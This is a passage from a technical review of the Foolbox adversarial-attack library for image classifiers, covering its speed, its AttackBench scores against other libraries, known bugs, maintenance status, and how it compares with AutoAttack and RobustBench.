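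That estimate is still uncertain because neither test reports repeated runs, the spread between them or the batch size. Kim's README also doesn't specify the number of PGD steps in its comparison, and its usage examples range from 4 to 40. Some of Catal and Günther's other figures are hard to believe. They report that AdvSecureNet's adversarial training on ImageNet ran 7.27 times faster on four GPUs than on one. Four GPUs should give at most about a fourfold gain, so the single-GPU run was probably slow for some other reason.

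The estimate is also weak evidence of the overhead in TensorFlow or JAX. Kim tested PyTorch models, and Catal and Günther probably did too, since theirs is a PyTorch toolkit and all seven toolkits supported PyTorch by then. The overhead could be larger in JAX, which gets much of its speed from compiling whole functions, while EagerPy runs an attack's operations one at a time.

A library for one framework can also make fuller use of that framework's other tools. *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering* (2022) presents the rAI-toolbox, whose developers chose to build it around a single framework and made it work with existing software for distributing work across machines. AdvSecureNet can divide an attack among several GPUs. With seven, it completed PGD-20 in 1.78 minutes, about half of Foolbox's time on one GPU. Foolbox has no built-in equivalent, but a user can split the images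 into groups and run a separate copy on each GPU.

Both tests used GPUs from 2018. On a newer GPU the model's calculations take less time, while EagerPy's Python code still runs on the CPU. The EagerPy wrapper could therefore account for a larger share of the total running time, especially when the model is small.

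## How well the attacks work, and who still uses them

A fast attack is of little use if it misses adversarial examples. Cinà and colleagues tested for this in AttackBench, which they released in 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Seven of the nine models had some defence. The implementations came from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library) and from the attacks' inventors.

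Every attack in the benchmark uses gradients, so the results don't cover the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or Foolbox's other attacks that need only the model's decisions.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Some attacks need more computation per step than others, so Cinà and colleagues limited passes through the model instead of steps. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward passes, which compute a prediction, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. After that, the benchmark gives the attack the correct label and a gradient of zero, so it can finish without crashing but can't improve.

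The benchmark also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run. Some attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better, so ordinary users may get worse results than the scores suggest.

Fixed-epsilon attacks don't minimize the perturbation, so Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest epsilon that works. For L-infinity, the search starts at an epsilon of 1/255, doubles it when the attack fails and halves it when the attack succeeds. Once it has one failure and one success, it narrows the range between those two epsilons. It splits the 2,000 passes across ten runs, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each, more than Foolbox's default for PGD.

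The score, called optimality, compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy with the best curve that all the attacks achieve together. For the best curve, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. The formula is:

optimality = (a × ε₀ − A) ÷ (a × ε₀ − A*)

Here a is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the epsilon at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve.

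Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack finds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Then ε₀ and a × ε₀ are both 0.04. The area under the best curve is the average of the four distances, 0.025. Another attack finds 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.05. Its last distance counts as 0.04 because the comparison stops there, so its area is 0.0275. Its score is (0.04 − 0.0275) ÷ (0.04 − 0.025), or 83%.

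An attack's final score on a dataset is its average over the models. The score is relative, so if every implementation misses an adversarial example, none of them scores lower for it.

Several of the authors have a stake in the results. Jérôme Rony wrote Adversarial Library and helped devise DDN, the top L2 attack. Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor helped devise σ-zero, the top L0 attack. Rony, Pintor and their co-author Luca Demetrio have also contributed to Foolbox, with 15 commits between them according to ecosyste.ms.

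### Foolbox's scores

Foolbox's best L-infinity result on CIFAR-10 is 94.6%, for the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. Only two versions of APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, scored higher, at 97.6% and 97.5%. For L2, Foolbox's DDN matched the top score of 92.9%. DDN also came first for L2 on ImageNet, with 98.6%.

The table compares some of Foolbox's CIFAR-10 scores with those of the same attack from another source. Where Cinà and colleagues report only individual scores for the five models, the table gives their average.

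| Attack | Norm | Foolbox | Same attack elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | L2 | 92.9% | 92.9% (Adversarial Library) |
| PGD | L-infinity | 91.2% | 93.2% (Adversarial Library) |
| FMN | L1 | 90.4% | 90.4% (Adversarial Library) |
| BIM | L2 | 88.3% | 22.6% (ART) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 78.6% | 78.3% (CleverHans) |
| FMN | L2 | 53.9% | 90.8% (Adversarial Library) |
| DeepFool | L2 | 40.6% | 40.7% (original code) |

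DeepFool's original code scored just as low, so the Foolbox implementation isn't the cause of the low score. The attack is fast, though, taking 21 seconds on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, compared with 262 for DDN.

Foolbox's FMN attack matches Adversarial Library's for L1 and L-infinity but performs far worse for L2, which suggests a bug or a poor default setting specific to Foolbox's L2 version. For L0, Foolbox's FMN crashed with an out-of-bounds error.

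The worst results came from the Brendel-Bethge attack, which Foolbox's own authors devised with two colleagues. It succeeded on 38% of inputs for L1 and L2 and 43% for L-infinity. Even these figures are too generous, because they include images that the models got wrong before any attack. The results for L2 on each model show how little the attack added:

| CIFAR-10 model | Wrong before the attack | Wrong after the attack | Backward passes |
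|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Certified defence | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and uses gradients to follow the boundary between classes towards the original. The undefended model's robustness can't explain why the attack failed on it, because DDN fooled that model on every image. The Brendel-Bethge attack made no backward passes, so it never reached its gradient steps, probably because it failed to find starting images. On the one model where it did reach them, its L-infinity version scored 90.7%, against 99.0% for the best attack.

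Relying on a single attack from a library is dangerous. A tester who ran only Brendel-Bethge on the undefended model would measure 94.6% robust accuracy at any epsilon.

AttackBench also has errors. The "before" figures in the table come from a torchattacks version of APGD that stopped after one forward pass. It found no adversarial examples, so its score should be zero, but the benchmark lists it at 66.2% on the undefended model. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

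### ART and CleverHans

For L1, ART's version of APGD scored about 26% on CIFAR-10, while the original code scored 90.9%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. ART runs the attack from five random starting points at each epsilon, and the original uses one. The extra runs use up the capped number of passes before the search can try smaller epsilons. Without the cap, the same code might get good results.

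Despite weaker results elsewhere, ART slightly outperformed Foolbox on the L2 version of PGD, averaging 82.4% to Foolbox's 79.7%. An attack's original code can also do worse than a library's version. For L2 on ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while Adversarial Library's version, which uses a different loss function by default, scored 95.9%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* recommends auditing an implementation before relying on it, and these cases show that the audit should include the default settings.

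No CleverHans attack reached the top five for any norm on either dataset. That is weak evidence against the library, because the CIFAR-10 results include only two of its attacks, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. FGSM does badly in every library, and CleverHans' Carlini-Wagner did about as well as Foolbox's.

### Run times and Adversarial Library

Unlike Foolbox, Rony's Adversarial Library supports only PyTorch, and its attacks are plain functions that call PyTorch directly, with as little abstraction as possible. Its main aim is efficiency, according to the README.

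AttackBench's summary seems to bear this out, but the times it lists come from different models. Foolbox's BIM took 692 seconds on the undefended model, and Adversarial Library's PGD took 282 on the model with extra training data, with nearly the same number of passes. PGD took 261 seconds on the undefended model, and BIM took 451 on the one with extra training data. On the other three models, BIM took 6 to 10 times as long as PGD.

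The gap nearly disappeared when the attacks ran on one image at a time, with Foolbox's BIM taking 10.2 seconds and Adversarial Library's PGD taking 10.0. These times must be for a single batch, since 1,000 steps on each of 10,000 images could not finish in ten seconds.

A likely reason is the search for the smallest epsilon. After the first run, some images in a batch need a larger epsilon and others a smaller one. Adversarial Library's PGD accepts a separate epsilon for each image, a feature that Rony added in version 0.2.0, according to the release notes in Adversarial Library (2023). Foolbox applies one epsilon to the whole batch, so the benchmark presumably has to split any batch of more than one image into groups and attack each group separately, which wastes much of the GPU's capacity.

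This is an inference, but other timings in Cinà and colleagues' tables fit it. On the undefended model, PGD took 727 seconds in Foolbox and between 696 and 799 in torchattacks, DeepRobust and ART, which also lack separate epsilons. Minimization attacks don't need the search, and Foolbox ran them about as fast as Adversarial Library did. DDN took 262 seconds in Foolbox and 260 in Adversarial Library, and L-infinity FMN took 263 and 271.

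The DDN and FMN times also support the earlier estimate that EagerPy slows a long attack on a PyTorch model by no more than a few per cent. Foolbox's disadvantage seems to come from searching for a different epsilon for each image. Testing a fixed list of epsilons, as Foolbox's interface encourages, avoids the problem.

### Bugs and maintenance

The release notes on ecosyste.ms list bug fixes to seven of version 3's attacks. Three releases fixed bugs in the Brendel-Bethge attack, all years before AttackBench. Version 3.3.0 fixed DDN, and 3.3.1 contained only a "serious bug fix" for an attack that adds black and white specks to an image. The notes credit Pintor for help with both.

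When AdamPGD was first released, it did not actually use the Adam optimizer. The next release, version 3.3.3, fixed this. The faulty attack ran without crashing, so users had no obvious sign of the problem, and anyone who compared it with ordinary PGD could have concluded that Adam made no difference. Version 3.3.3 also added a check that input images lie within the model's stated range of pixel values, which catches a common user error.

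These fixes show that users were examining the code and the developers were responding. This activity has largely stopped. Zimmermann published the last three releases, and the latest, 3.3.4 from early 2024, was still current in December 2026. It predates AttackBench, so the L0 crash in FMN probably remains in the version users install.

Rauber and colleagues still list PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, as the version they test with, alongside TensorFlow 2.6.3 and a JAX version number that looks like a misprint. They expect newer versions to work. Adversarial Library requires PyTorch 2.0 or later, so anyone who installs both libraries has to run Foolbox with a newer PyTorch than the one listed.

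Rauber and colleagues released the latest version of EagerPy even earlier, on 8 August 2021. Every Foolbox attack depends on it, so a change in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX that breaks EagerPy could break many attacks at once.

The repository shows little sign of renewed activity. In June 2026 ecosyste.ms recorded a push on 3 December 2025 but no commits, new issues or pull requests in the past year. The push may have gone to a side branch. Twenty-nine issues were open, and issues had taken an average of 12 months to close. Rony, by contrast, released version 0.2.8 of Adversarial Library in June 2026.

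### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who propose a new defence now usually test it with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of APGD, the minimization attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Users don't have to choose any settings, which removes one source of the mistakes that Carlini and colleagues warned about.

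*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes an example that compares Foolbox's PGD with a shortened AutoAttack. Both attack a robust CIFAR-10 model on the same 50 images, at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The model classifies 46 images correctly before the attacks. PGD with default settings leaves 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58.0%. The shortened AutoAttack, which uses only the two kinds of APGD, leaves 26, or 52.0%. Foolbox's result therefore overstates the model's robustness on these images by at least six percentage points. Fifty images are too few to estimate the typical gap, and more steps or repeated runs of PGD might have narrowed it.

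RobustBench can standardize its test partly because it restricts which defences may enter. Croce and colleagues generally exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimization loop to make each prediction. Testing these models requires attacks tailored to the defence, and a general library provides parts for building them.

Testing at a single epsilon is another limitation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), by Scionis, Melis, Pintor and colleagues, shows that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the epsilon chosen. When they varied the L2 epsilon on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. They propose using sets of minimization attacks instead. With 4,000 passes per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, their L2 set matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. For L-infinity, the best result was 10 of 13.

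The method of Scionis and colleagues resembles the 2017 proposal by Rauber, Brendel and Bethge to combine many attacks, but it also chooses the attacks and divides a limited number of passes among them. Foolbox has several suitable attacks, including DDN and the L1 and L-infinity versions of FMN. However, PyTorch users can find these and more in Adversarial Library, which has been maintained recently. Foolbox's remaining advantages are that it supports TensorFlow and JAX and has attacks that need only a model's decisions. Every classification attack in Adversarial Library requires access to the model's internals.

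### Recent use

Cinà and colleagues recently ran Foolbox in AttackBench to compare implementations, as Catal and Günther had done earlier to compare speed. SecML-Torch, a PyTorch toolkit for testing and improving robustness, has its own attacks and also lets users run those from Foolbox and Adversarial Library through optional plug-ins.

Researchers who need only a robustness figure can use AutoAttack directly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, examines how robustness relates to the privacy of training data. It evaluates each model with AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images at several L-infinity epsilons.

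Foolbox still appears in lists of the main tools. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) include it alongside ART and CleverHans, but they object that most such tools generate attacks without a systematic way to compare the results. They also argue that the usual norms suit tabular data poorly, because a small change can produce an impossible record, such as one that belongs to two categories at once. Their own tool, AURORA, gives less weight to unrealistic examples.

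Foolbox had 2,966 stars on GitHub in June 2026, about twice as many as in 2020. PyPI recorded 13,827 downloads in a month, but an earlier snapshot of the library's page showed 4,305. Automated systems often download packages repeatedly, so neither download figure is a reliable count of users.
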